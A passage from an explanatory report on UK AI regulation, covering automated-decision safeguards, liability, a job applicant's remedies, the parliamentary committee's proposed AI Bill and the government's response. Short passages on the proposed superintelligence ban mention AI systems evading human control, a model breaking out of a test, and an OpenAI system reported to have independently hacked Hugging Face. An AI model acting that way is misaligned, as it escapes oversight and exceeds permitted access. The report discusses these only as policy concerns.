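- let them obtain human intervention
- let them contest it

The old restriction still applies, in modified form, to special category data. Software alone may not use such data to make a significant decision unless the person has given explicit consent, or there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or authorised by law. But sex and age, which are protected characteristics under the Equality Act, are not special category data, so a program that marks women down for career breaks can fall under the looser rules.

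Under a separate version of the rules, the police can withhold the four safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker, because their rules apply only if the process gave no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the decision. On a plain reading, a decision would fall outside those rules if an officer could have intervened but never looked at the case.

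Campaigners see the 2025 Act as a clear loss. The legal charity Public Law Project told Parliament that the bill would remove people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement. The right would remain only where special category data was used. Hooper said most non-governmental organisations would describe the protections as watered down. Malcolm replied, in effect, that the safeguards were still central to the law and that his office would write a code explaining them.

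For recruitment, the practical change may be smaller than either side suggests. An employer with thousands of applicants could already try to argue that automated screening was necessary for entering into a contract with the applicants it hired. It no longer has to make that argument, and is less likely to face legal trouble if the argument was weak.

The committee says the safeguards need greater clarity. One reason is that the Act does not specify how much human involvement is "meaningful". Organisations must consider, among other things, how far a decision relies on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person). Ministers can make regulations specifying that particular cases do or do not count, if both Houses approve. The ICO consulted on its own draft guidance in spring 2026, and the law firm Slaughter and May reports that the draft required human involvement to be active and not tokenistic.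 An article on the legal site Chambers adds that the reviewer must have the authority to change the outcome and be able to influence it before it takes effect. The recruiter who clicked the reject button would probably fail that test, but it is less clear whether someone who spent 20 seconds on each application would.

The safeguards are also vague. The Act requires "information about decisions" but does not specify whether this includes the reasons for them. A rejected applicant can obtain human intervention, but the Act does not specify whether the human must reconsider the whole application or how quickly. In the impact assessment for its draft guidance, the ICO acknowledged uncertainty about both the scope of the rules and the safeguards. Ministers can add detail through regulations, and some vagueness is useful in a law that covers everything from loans to job applications. But until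 the details are settled, an applicant has to decide whether to complain without knowing exactly what she was entitled to.

A more basic problem is that human review plays two roles in data protection law, as the law firm Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains: it determines whether a decision counts as solely automated, and it is also something an organisation must do to comply. If a human was meaningfully involved in the original decision, the person affected has no right under these rules to a human review afterwards, or to any of the other safeguards. The employer is the first to judge whether the involvement was meaningful. If it wrongly decides that its recruiter was meaningfully involved, it may tell the applicant nothing, and she will have little reason to suspect a mistake. The old Article 22 had the same weakness, and the 2025 Act did not fix it.

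### Who pays when something goes wrong

The Joint Committee on Human Rights says in the summary of its report that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and less ability to prevent the harm. Developers do this mainly through contracts. Hooper said the law leaves two businesses to work out between themselves what is reasonable.

Suppose the vendor charges the supermarket £20,000 a year and its contract limits its liability to one year's fees. If the program discriminates and the supermarket has to pay £200,000 in compensation, it can recover at most £20,000 from the vendor and must pay the other £180,000 itself. The vendor may have signed a similar contract with the company that made the foundation model, in which case that company could pay nothing. The contracts do not reduce what the supermarket owes the applicants, but they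 determine which company bears the cost, and this affects how much each will spend on preventing discrimination.

Hooper also worried about insurance. She said that US insurers were asking regulators for permission to exclude many AI-related liabilities because they could not quantify the risk. If developers can't insure against a risk, they have even more reason to pass it on to their customers. When the customer is a council or government department, the taxpayer pays. Her evidence explains how developers pass on liability, but she gave no figures for how common such contract terms are.

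The Ada Lovelace Institute has pointed out that foundation models make it harder to decide who should be responsible, because a single model can support a wide range of uses. It would be unreasonable to expect a supermarket to find a bias that the model's developer had missed, or to blame the developer for everything a customer does. Police forces, for example, lobbied for a face recognition setting that they had been told was biased, and they would have escaped liability under a rule that made only the developer liable. Hooper's proposal avoids this problem by spreading liability across the whole AI lifecycle. Lefley compared it to the law on knives, which restricts who can make and sell them as well as what people do with them.

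The more immediate problem for the person harmed is usually the difficulty of bringing a claim. Birtwistle cited a legal analysis, which his institute had commissioned from the data rights agency AWO, that found the ways of enforcing data and human rights would not work in most cases for most people, because claims are expensive and unlikely to succeed. Judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, doesn't apply to private companies. Lefley said there had been only one case about police face recognition because of the time and cost of bringing one, not because police rarely use it.

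### What a rejected job applicant can do

In the supermarket example, a woman applies for a job, gets a rejection email the same evening and suspects that the CV program scores women lower than men. Under these laws, the supermarket, the program's vendor and the developer of the underlying foundation model each have different obligations to her.

| Company | What it owes her | Her likely claim |
|---|---|---|
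| Supermarket | No discrimination, fair use of her data, and the four safeguards if no human was meaningfully involved | Discrimination, data protection or both |
| Vendor | Mainly to keep her data secure and use it only as the supermarket instructs, with wider duties if it uses her CV for its own purposes | Weak, unless it misused her data |
| Foundation model developer | Data protection duties if it holds her data, but normally none arising from the rejection | Probably none |

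The supermarket's position is the clearest. It is the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use her data. Under Article 22C, the controller must provide the safeguards even when another company makes the decision on its behalf, so buying the program from a vendor doesn't remove that duty. The Equality Act also applies to how the supermarket chooses staff. The other two companies did not consider her for a job, so she would normally have no discrimination claim against them unless they had knowingly helped the supermarket discriminate.

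To win a claim for indirect discrimination, she would have to show that the supermarket's use of the scores put women at a particular disadvantage and that she was one of the women affected. The supermarket could defend itself by proving that the program was a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, such as handling many applications.

She would not have to explain how the program worked. In Essop v Home Office (2017), older and ethnic minority civil servants had failed a promotion test more often than others, for reasons nobody could identify. The Supreme Court held that claimants need not show why a rule disadvantages their group. The "black box" is therefore less of an obstacle than it first appears, because she mainly needs statistics showing the disadvantage.

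Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications applied, and the program passed 300 of the men but only 200 of the women. That would be strong evidence of unequal treatment, because a program that treated the sexes equally would produce a gap that large by chance less than once in a million times. But the applicant has seen only her own result. If she found nine other women and ten men who had applied, and learned that three of the men and two of the women had passed, she would still have almost no evidence either way.

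The applicant also couldn't tell from the totals whether she was rejected because of the disparity. If women had passed at the same rate as men, 100 of the 800 women the program rejected would have got through, or roughly one in eight.

*Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026) calls for a "reverse burden of proof" in cases of algorithmic discrimination. The Equality Act already partly reverses the burden. Once a claimant proves facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. But those first facts are hard for a job applicant to get, because the employer holds the records and may never have compiled the figures.

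Her data protection claim depends instead on whether a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. Rejection from a job is likely to count as a significant decision, since the ICO treated the effects of recruitment tools on candidates as legal or similarly significant. A rejection within minutes of applying would suggest that nobody had read her CV, but if it took two weeks, she could hardly guess whether anyone had. If a recruiter had read her application properly and disagreed with the score, the special safeguards would not apply, though equality law and the general data protection rules still would.

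She should complain to the supermarket first and request a copy of her data. Since 19 June 2026, organisations have had to follow a statutory procedure for data protection complaints, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. They must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days, the National Law Review reports. The supermarket only has to make a "reasonable and proportionate" search for her data, which might turn up her score but would not normally give her other applicants' results.

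If the supermarket's answer is unsatisfactory, she can complain to the ICO about the use of her data. The ICO can investigate and impose a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, for breaches of the automated decision rules. It can't award her compensation, so she would have to go to court for that. A discrimination claim would go to an employment tribunal, and she would have only months to bring it, so she may not be able to wait for the ICO to finish.

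The EHRC may support an important case but does not decide individual complaints. Stephenson described one case it had backed, in which an Uber Eats driver could not log on to work because face recognition software, which was worse at recognising Black faces, did not recognise him. He struggled to resolve the problem without going to court, which he could not have afforded without the EHRC's help. The case shows that people can use existing law against AI, but those whose cases the EHRC does not choose may be unable to afford to.

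### Missing laws and unenforced ones

Some of these problems arise because organisations don't follow existing law, though the committee presents most of them as gaps that a new AI Bill should fill. One way to tell a gap in the law from a failure to follow it is to ask whether the harm would still happen if every regulator had unlimited staff and money.

With unlimited staff, the ICO could visit every large employer, find the recruiters who were approving scores without reading applications, and order employers to provide the safeguards. It already expects employers to test recruitment tools regularly and review them for bias every month, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The EHRC could demand the supermarket's figures for men and women. Stephenson said her organisation's difficulty with discriminatory AI was "less about powers" under the Equality Act and more about capacity. A new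 statute that repeated these duties would achieve little unless someone enforced it. The regulators' testimony is fairly strong evidence on this point, although they have some interest in saying they need money more than they need a new regulator alongside them.

More staff would not give the ICO the power to veto the release of a CV program, or AISI the power to insist on testing a foundation model. Nor would more staff stop a vendor from limiting its liability by contract, or give an applicant the four safeguards when a human had been meaningfully involved. Those changes need new laws, which only Parliament can pass. The problem with the government's algorithm register involves both poor enforcement and a missing law, because officials are ignoring a rule that ministers made mandatory without putting it into statute. Ministers could insist on compliance now, but a later government could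 drop the requirement just as easily.

The rules on automated decisions need to be clearer and better enforced. The ICO can already act against an employer whose recruiters never open an application. It will find a 20-second reading much harder to challenge until the law or its own guidance makes clear whether that is enough human involvement.

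## What the committee says an adequate law would contain

The committee wants Parliament to pass a dedicated AI Bill, but it did not draft one. Rijo reports that the committee wanted broad principles in the statute and the detail in codes of practice, because a code is quicker to update than an Act. That makes sense for a technology that changes every few months, but companies can't yet tell exactly what they would have to do, because much of that depends on codes that nobody has written.

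### Duties graded by risk

The Bill would sort AI systems and models into risk levels and put heavier duties on the riskier ones. The committee's examples of low-risk uses are planning social events, shopping and simple administrative tasks. The supermarket's CV program would probably rank much higher, since it helps decide who gets a job.

A foundation model is harder to grade because the same model can plan a birthday party and rank job applicants. Every large model is high-risk if regulators grade it by the worst thing a customer might do with it, but if they grade it by its most common use, its developer may have very few duties, which would defeat the committee's aim of reaching developers. In its press notice, the Joint Committee on Human Rights addresses part of this problem by grading duties according to a company's role in the supply chain as well as the gravity of the risk, so a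 model's developer might have to fix only the problems it can.

The main duty is due diligence, which means looking for foreseeable harm and taking reasonable steps to prevent it. It would apply to everyone who designs, develops or deploys a high-risk system. The committee argues that existing laws "are not directed to the actor that may be best placed" to find and avert a risk (quoted in So, 2026, *Human rights committee urges UK government to introduce new AI legislation*).

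In the supermarket example, the foundation model's developer might have to test whether the model rates identical CVs differently when a man's name replaces a woman's, and give its customers the results. The vendor could run the same test on the finished program and repeat it after every major update. The supermarket could count how many men and women the program passes each month. (These checks are illustrations. For the actual scope of the duties, the committee pointed to the EU's AI Act as a possible starting point.)

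A statutory duty would stop the vendor from using its contract to escape all responsibility, because a contract with a customer can't cancel a duty that a regulator enforces. But it would not necessarily change who pays compensation. A supermarket whose vendor has capped its liability would still pay most of the compensation, unless the new law also restricts such caps or lets applicants sue the vendor directly.

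### The proposed bans

Rijo reports that the committee wants to ban subliminal techniques and "emotional inference" by AI, along with "inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data". It would also ban the development and provision of very powerful AI systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including systems that can evade effective human control. Its two examples are superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The committee notes that UK law has no equivalent bans.

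A public consultation would settle the precise list of bans. The committee has therefore decided roughly what should be banned, but not the exact limits of each ban. Its press notice is more tentative than the report. It describes subliminal techniques, profiling and biometric data as "potential areas for action" and does not mention emotional inference or superintelligence.

The consultation would have many cases to consider, because each ban has an obvious target and some much less obvious ones. The examples in this table are not the committee's.

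| Proposed ban | Probably covered | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal techniques | An advert that flashes an image too briefly for anyone to notice | A companion app that openly begs a lonely user not to log off |
| Emotional inference | Software that rates how enthusiastic employees look | A chatbot that recognises distress in a message and suggests a helpline |
| Inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data | A company that copies strangers' photographs to sell a face search service | Police who scan a crowd for a murder suspect |
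| Very powerful systems | A superintelligence that its developer could not shut down | A model that breaks out of a test once |

"Emotional inference" is probably the term that most needs narrowing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that EU law defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. The EU's ban applies only in workplaces and education. The committee's phrase is not limited to biometric data or to those settings. Language models routinely infer emotions from ordinary text, and it is hard to see how one could write a tactful reply to a bereaved customer without doing so. Read literally, the committee's ban would cover nearly every chatbot, which it can hardly have intended.

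"Subliminal" sounds more precise, but the EU's experience suggests that it would also need detailed guidance. The European guidelines on the equivalent ban, which also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, list four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply and then analyse a fifth, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

The word "inappropriate" leaves open whether police could keep using live face recognition, and Amnesty and the Home Office would interpret it in opposite ways. One option would be to define it using the Article 8 test, which depends mainly on proportionality. A ban defined that way would add few restrictions on the police, whom Article 8 already binds, but would add many on a supermarket scanning faces at its doors. If the committee wants police to stop scanning crowds altogether, the Bill will have to prohibit it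 explicitly.

### The ban on superintelligence

The most far-reaching ban is the one on very powerful systems. It goes further than the separate bill that Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026, the day before the committee agreed its report. That bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The committee's ban also covers AGI, which is a big difference because some people think the best current models are already AGI.

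The committee attaches a condition about serious harm, so it would not ban a system merely for being intelligent. But existing systems might meet that condition. In July 2026, as So notes, an OpenAI system independently hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If that shows a capacity to evade effective human control, the ban would cover a system that already exists. Otherwise, the Bill would have to specify how much worse an incident must be.

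Another difficulty is that the ban covers development, but a developer often learns what a model can do only by training and testing it, and by then the developer may have broken the law. A workable ban would need to use something that a company can measure in advance, such as the computing power that a training run will use, or warning signs in smaller or half-trained versions. But developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power, so a fixed limit goes out of date, and a half-trained model may lack a dangerous ability that the finished one has.

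The case for banning superintelligence depends mostly on whether anyone could control it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, has long argued that nobody could. If he is right, requiring approval makes little sense, because no developer could ever show that its system was safe. Someone who thinks control is a hard but solvable engineering problem would prefer to treat superintelligence like other high-risk systems and approve it once the evidence of safety is good enough.

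A British ban would also not stop a company in California or Beijing from building a superintelligence. Under the committee's wording, the company could not provide it in the UK, but a system that escaped human control could still reach British computers. The ban therefore makes most sense as a step towards an international agreement.

### Approval before use

High-risk systems that are not banned would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy them, much as medicines do. The regulators told the committee that they could not veto a new AI product, and this requirement would fill that gap.

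The new AI regulator is the obvious body to grant approvals, but existing regulators have expertise it would lack. The medicines regulator, for example, knows far more about diagnosing cancer than a new AI body would. The Bill would have to specify whether the maker of a diagnostic tool needs one approval or two.

The workload could be large. Suppose there are 2,000 high-risk products on the UK market and each takes one assessor 30 working days to review. At 220 working days a year, clearing them within a year would take:

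2,000 × 30 ÷ 220 ≈ 273 assessors

If half of the products then changed enough each year to need another review, the regulator would need about 136 assessors permanently. Both starting figures are guesses. The number of assessors would depend mostly on how widely the Bill defines high risk and how big an update has to be before approval lapses. The committee says the law should not place unjustified burdens on businesses. A narrow high-risk category would help avoid them, but it would leave more people without the protection.

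Approval also has to cover how the deployer will use a system, and somebody has to check later that the deployer has kept to the approved use. The police forces that lobbied over face recognition wanted a different similarity threshold for the same software, so a regulator that approved the software and ignored the threshold would have missed the problem. Approving each force's use separately could mean 43 approvals for one product.

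### Notice, explanation and human review

Transparency duties would apply across the AI lifecycle. Organisations that deploy systems with significant effects on people would have to say when they are using AI, so the rejected applicant would know that software had scored her CV. They would also have to give a "full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for", in the wording Rijo quotes.

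That phrase covers a system's purpose, which any employer can explain. It does not clearly entitle the applicant to know why she got a low score, and if the model is complex, the employer may be unable to find out. The more modest duty would still help her, because once she knows about the program, she can ask for her data, compare her experience with other applicants' or take the case to a regulator.

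The committee wants stronger UK GDPR rules and clearer safeguards on automated decisions. It adds in the press notice that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" does not count as meaningful involvement. That rule would cover the recruiter who rejects 380 applications with one click. The ICO's draft guidance already suggested something similar, so the main gain would be putting the rule into statute, where a court would have to apply it.

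The harder case is an applicant whose CV a recruiter did read, but while heavily influenced by the score. Under the 2025 Act she gets none of the special safeguards, because a human was meaningfully involved. Stricter rules on what "meaningful" means would bring more decisions under the safeguards, but applicants would still get none of them when the human involvement met the new standard. Giving her a right to a second look would require a different reform, such as extending the safeguards to every significant decision in which AI played a substantial part.

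### The regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a single, independent body, created by statute, to oversee all this. It would monitor harms and risks, set codes of practice and transparency requirements, punish wrongdoing and act as the central point of contact for people with concerns about AI. Rijo adds that it would be able to pull systems off the market.

The power to withdraw a system may matter more than the power to fine. A large developer can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but an order to stop selling a product ends the harm immediately. Such an order also hurts innocent customers, such as a hospital that relies on the product, so a regulator might hesitate to issue one against a foundation model that thousands of other products depend on.

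A single statutory body would give the rejected applicant a place to start, but it would still overlap with existing regulators because her complaint would concern equality law and data protection as well as AI. Regulators and campaigners disagree about whether a single body is the best solution.

### The Framework Convention

The committee wants the Bill to give full effect to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. The UK signed this treaty on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, but has not ratified it. Signing shows an intention to join, but only ratification binds a country to the treaty's duties. Even then, the treaty would not change UK law, and claimants could not rely on it directly in a British court, unless Parliament legislated. ECNL's *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025), which the European civil society group submitted as evidence, urged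 the government to speed up ratification.

The Convention requires each country to make sure that activities across the AI lifecycle are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets out principles such as transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability, and then some more practical duties. Countries must:

- assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, with measures that fit the severity and likelihood of the harm
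- make effective remedies available, including enough information for people to contest a decision
- tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and not a human, where appropriate
- have at least one independent body overseeing compliance

The treaty's reach over companies is weaker than this list suggests. Its duties apply in full to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. For other private companies, a country must address the risks, but it may either apply the treaty's duties to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. A government that prefers light regulation could pick the second option and argue that its existing laws are appropriate, which would leave the supermarket and its vendor in much the same position as before.

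The treaty also has large exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international human rights law. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a very powerful model largely outside the treaty, whereas the committee's ban would cover the training.

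The Convention comes into force about three months after five countries, at least three of them Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It binds only the countries that have ratified it, and they report to one another on what they have done. No court hears complaints under the Convention, and nobody can fine a country for ignoring it.

The committee's proposals go well beyond the Convention. Under the Convention, governments must consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium, but it does not ban any. It calls for testing before first use only "where appropriate", and has no general system of prior approval. A country could comply with every article and still lack much of what the committee recommends, so ratification is weak evidence that its law is adequate.

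### Seven tests for comparing countries

The seven tests below are an interpretation of the committee's recommendations. The committee did not publish a checklist for judging a country's AI law. From here on, "the committee's standard" means these seven tests.

| Test | A country passes if its law |
|---|---|
| 1. Duties on developers as well as deployers | makes those who design or train AI take steps to prevent harm |
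| 2. Obligations graded by risk | puts heavier duties on systems that can do more damage |
| 3. Bans | prohibits the most dangerous uses and systems |
| 4. Approval before high-risk use | stops a high-risk system from launching until an authorised body approves it |
| 5. Notice and explanation | makes organisations tell people when AI significantly affects them, and what it is for |
| 6. A usable remedy with real human review | lets people challenge a decision in practice, before someone who can change it |
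| 7. An independent regulator | gives a body outside ministers' control the power to test and withdraw systems |

The first five tests closely follow the committee's recommendations. The sixth combines its proposals on automated decisions with its wider complaint that people can't get redress. The seventh includes the power to test because the committee criticised regulators' lack of it. The seventh is also more lenient than the committee's proposal, since a country with several strong regulators could pass, whereas the committee wants a single regulator.

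The third test covers both manipulative AI and superintelligence. A country could ban the first and do nothing about the second, and a single pass or fail would hide that difference. The tests also measure what a law requires, so a country could pass all seven without enforcing any of the requirements.

### How high the bar is

Few countries could be expected to pass seven separate tests. Suppose a country with a serious AI law had an 80% chance of passing each one, and that the results were independent. Its chance of passing all seven would be:

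0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21

Four out of five such countries would fail at least one test. The true chance of passing them all would be higher than 21%, because the results are not independent and a government that regulates developers is also more likely to create a regulator. Even so, if "fit for purpose" means passing every test, a country can do most things well and still fail.

The ban on superintelligence makes this worse. In the United States, too, such a ban was only a proposal in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill containing one, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). If no country has enacted one, every country fails the strictest version of the third test, whether it protects job applicants very well or not at all, so readers learn very little about any country from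 the verdict.

Still, a standard can be right even if every country fails it. In the 1950s, few countries required drug makers to prove that a new medicine was safe in pregnancy, and thalidomide showed that the rest were wrong not to. Sobel could similarly argue that we should expect every country to fail on AI, because the technology is new and governments have been slow.

That defence works if each test is necessary, and some look more necessary than others. People could hardly defend their rights without notice or a usable remedy. The need for prior approval is more debatable, because a country could instead make developers pay in full for any harm and require them to carry insurance. That might prevent as much discrimination without making products wait for approval. Such a country would fail the fourth test but still protect its people fairly well. A failed test is therefore a reason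 to check whether the country addresses that harm in another way.

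## The government's case: existing law first, then international agreement

Ministers believe the UK can protect people from AI without a dedicated statute. They argue that existing laws cover most of the harm, and that newer dangers, such as a system escaping human control, call for an international agreement. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, defended the existing laws before the committee on 25 February 2026, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out his plan for an agreement on 30 November.

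### Why ministers think existing law works

Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights at its February hearing that an organisation has the same legal responsibilities whether it uses AI or an older statistical method (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). On this view, a supermarket that unfairly rejects women breaks the Equality Act whether the cause is a language model, a spreadsheet or a prejudiced manager.

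Relying on existing law has advantages. The laws are already in force, so nobody has to wait for Parliament to pass a bill and a new regulator to write its codes. They also apply whether or not a system counts as AI. The formula behind the A-level grading scandal was too simple to meet many definitions of AI, but equality and data protection law still applied to it. Regulators who have spent years on one field are also more likely than a new AI body to notice when a product in that field behaves strangely.

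Narayan thought it easier to regulate specific harms than AI in general. His example was AI that can create child sexual abuse material, where the government had decided to make model developers' criminal liability explicit. A narrow offence like that is easier to write and enforce than a duty to avoid all harm.

Baroness Chakrabarti told Narayan that the UK requires prior approval for medicines but not for AI. Narayan replied that AI was much more like the internet than a medicine, and that most regulators check whether a product complies with the law after its release. He said AISI filled part of the gap by testing large models before release and helping developers reduce the risks, though this work does not extend to programs that screen CVs.

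The harm-by-harm approach also depends on someone looking for the harms. Dame Chi Onwurah, an MP who joined the session as a guest, said the Commons science committee had asked in 2023 for an analysis of gaps in AI regulation. Narayan said he had not seen "a single look" at the question. He was fairly confident about his own department but couldn't say whether regulators elsewhere had reviewed their rules. He also couldn't say how anyone monitors the four safeguards on automated decisions, and offered to write to the committee about it.

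He did describe one gap the government had found. The Online Safety Act covers search services, pornography sites and services where users interact with one another, so a chatbot that offers none of these can fall outside it. Ministers asked Parliament for a power to bring such chatbots within the law. Narayan said that conversations across Parliament had drawn attention to the gap, and that meetings with bereaved families had been one reason to act quickly.

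That is a reasonable way to find harms that people can see, but it is much less likely to reveal the harm to a job applicant who never learns that software scored her CV, because she has no reason to contact her MP. Lord Murray of Blidworth gave a similar example from the public sector, a benefit fraud algorithm that produced discriminatory results. He said the government had become aware of it only because campaign groups challenged it.

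Narayan was also cautious about whether people could get redress. He said they could bring claims in contract or tort (the law of civil wrongs), complain to the ICO or use the reporting systems for online platforms. But he worried that people who cause harm would automate faster than the regulators trying to stop them, and he pointed to a new fund to help regulators build their AI skills. His "instinctive view" was that the government needed to keep a very close eye on the present arrangements, and he did not claim that they were good enough.

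### What the Bridges case shows

A successful lawsuit is the best test of the claim that existing law works. In December 2017, South Wales Police used live face recognition in a Cardiff shopping street while Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was there. They used it again three months later at a protest he attended outside an arms fair. Bridges sued with help from the campaign group Liberty. The High Court ruled against him in September 2019, but he won in the Court of Appeal on 11 August 2020.

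The Court of Appeal found three breaches of laws that Parliament had not written with face recognition in mind:

- **Privacy.** The interference with Article 8 rights did not have a good enough legal basis, because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.
- **Data protection.** The force's assessment of the privacy risks was inadequate, because it failed to deal with that problem.
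- **Equality.** The force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the court held that this did not release the police from their own duty to check.

Bridges only had to show that the police had not properly checked whether the software was biased. He did not have to prove that it was, and the court had no clear evidence of bias. This makes the public sector equality duty quite a powerful tool against opaque systems, and it supports Narayan's view that old laws can apply to new technology.

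However, the court rejected the argument that the scanning was disproportionate. It thought the effect on Bridges was negligible, and that a negligible effect on one person does not count for more because many others experience it too. That reasoning counts against the committee's argument, which treats the scale of AI as a main reason for concern. The argument still holds where each error does serious harm, such as a wrongful arrest, but it is weaker where a camera scans a passer-by and the police discard the image at once.

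South Wales Police stopped live scanning after the judgment. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for officers, issued national guidance on live face recognition in 2022, and the National Physical Laboratory tested the software for bias. The force then resumed scanning. The ruling led to better rules and testing but did not end the scanning permanently, which is a fair result if the rules were the problem.

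Few people would go through what Bridges did over a scan that lasted a fraction of a second. The judgment came more than two and a half years after the first scan. He raised money from the public and had the support of a national organisation, and he received a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully but no compensation.

A precedent also has to be enforced. After Bridges, every police force should have known it had to investigate bias in its software. Yet forces later lobbied to keep a biased setting on the tool for retrospective searches, and the Home Office has since announced stronger laws for police face recognition. These events are hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law was sufficient in the one area where a court had examined it closely.

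The precedent would only be of limited help to the rejected job applicant, because only the data protection ground has a close equivalent for private companies. To claim discrimination, she would still need the supermarket's figures, whereas Bridges only had to show that the police had not checked for bias.

### Would a general AI law go out of date?

Narayan told the committee that "static forms of regulation" may not suit a technology that changes quickly. He preferred methods such as the planned AI Growth Lab, where companies could test products under relaxed rules. The government had consulted on which rules the lab should never relax, and he said the first three areas that came to mind were human rights, workers' rights and intellectual property.

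The Online Safety Act supports his point. Parliament spent years on it, and chatbots were already popular when it became law in October 2023, but its categories still left some of them out. A detailed AI Act could easily have similar gaps, for example by regulating chatbots carefully but including little about agents.

But ministers can't rely too heavily on this argument while also saying that the existing laws work. The Human Rights Act dates from 1998 and the Equality Act from 2010, long before large language models, yet Narayan argues that both apply to AI perfectly well. They have lasted because they describe what people are entitled to without specifying the technology. The committee's proposed Bill could last for the same reason, because it would leave the detail to codes of practice.

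The government uses a similar method when it does legislate. For chatbots, it sought a power to act later rather than a finished set of rules. Ministers and the committee seem to agree that a law can be flexible, but to disagree about how much of AI it should cover. If ministers or regulators write the most important rules after a law is passed, Parliament has less say over them.

### Would it cost growth?

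When Lord Alton asked whether the government was putting innovation ahead of regulation, Narayan replied, "Too often, we think of these as involving trade-offs," and said he was more interested in where innovation and safety overlap. Smith (2026), a critic of regulation, makes the growth argument more bluntly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece for UnHerd. Smith argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and that regulatory friction is already delaying access to them.

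Nobody can measure the effect of an AI law that the UK has not passed, but economists have studied other regulations. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied French labour laws, many of which apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. They found that firms just below this threshold were less likely to innovate than firms further away from it, apparently because growing would bring them under the extra rules. Using a model of the whole economy, they estimated that the rules reduced innovation by roughly 5%, mainly in small improvements rather than major breakthroughs.

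This is good evidence that regulation can discourage innovation, because the threshold allows a comparison of similar firms. It also suggests that if the committee's proposals sharply increase duties once a product counts as "high-risk", some companies will keep their products just outside that category, even when a better product would fall inside it. But the 5% can't be assumed to apply to an AI law, which would impose costs on a firm for what its product does, whereas French labour law imposes them for employing people.

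Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found a much larger effect from the EU's data protection law in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), which followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps halved after it took effect. They also estimated that the law would reduce the benefit users got from apps by about a third in the long run.

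Those numbers are alarming for anyone proposing a new technology law, but the study relies mainly on changes over time. Because the app store is global, the study had no clear comparison group of apps that the law didn't affect. Other changes to the store around 2018 could account for part of the fall. The estimate of lost benefits also leaves out the value of the privacy people gained, which was the purpose of the law. The duties the committee proposes would apply mostly to riskier systems, whereas the GDPR reached almost any small app that collected personal data.

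The most directly relevant figures are about AI models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Smith presents this as a warning about regulation, but the UK had no AI Act and still had well over half the EU's rate. Even if the EU's AI Act caused the whole difference, copying it would affect about four more releases in every 100:

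11% − 7% = 4 percentage points

The true effect of the AI Act could be smaller, because the EU has other technology laws that the UK lacks. It could be larger if companies already hold models back from the UK because they prefer to launch across Europe at the same time. A simple count also treats every release as equally important. Waiting six months for the best model for finding security flaws could do more damage than missing several minor updates.

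Lord Alton answered the growth argument by saying that guardrails build public trust, and that without trust the country would not get the full benefit of AI. Narayan largely agreed. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also argues that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it.

The argument is plausible for a hospital or a council, which may refuse to buy a system that nobody has independently checked. It is weaker for consumer products, since people use plenty of services they don't trust. Alton also put it to the minister as a question and gave no figures. The evidence here suggests that a badly designed AI law could do real harm, but the studies don't show that the committee's version would do more harm than good. That would depend largely on how many products it treated as high-risk and how long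 approval took.

### From a promised AI law to a cyber security clause

The 2024 King's Speech promised a law on the most powerful models, and that November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary under Keir Starmer, told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate within a year. He wanted to make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to give AISI more independence from ministers. In June 2025, the Guardian reported that he had delayed the law by at least another year in favour of a larger bill that would also cover copyright. Kyle left the post that September, and no bill followed.

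When Narayan gave evidence in February 2026, he no longer seemed to think AISI needed legal powers. He said its access to unreleased models was unmatched in the world and that he had seen no reason to change how it was set up, though he would keep the question under review.

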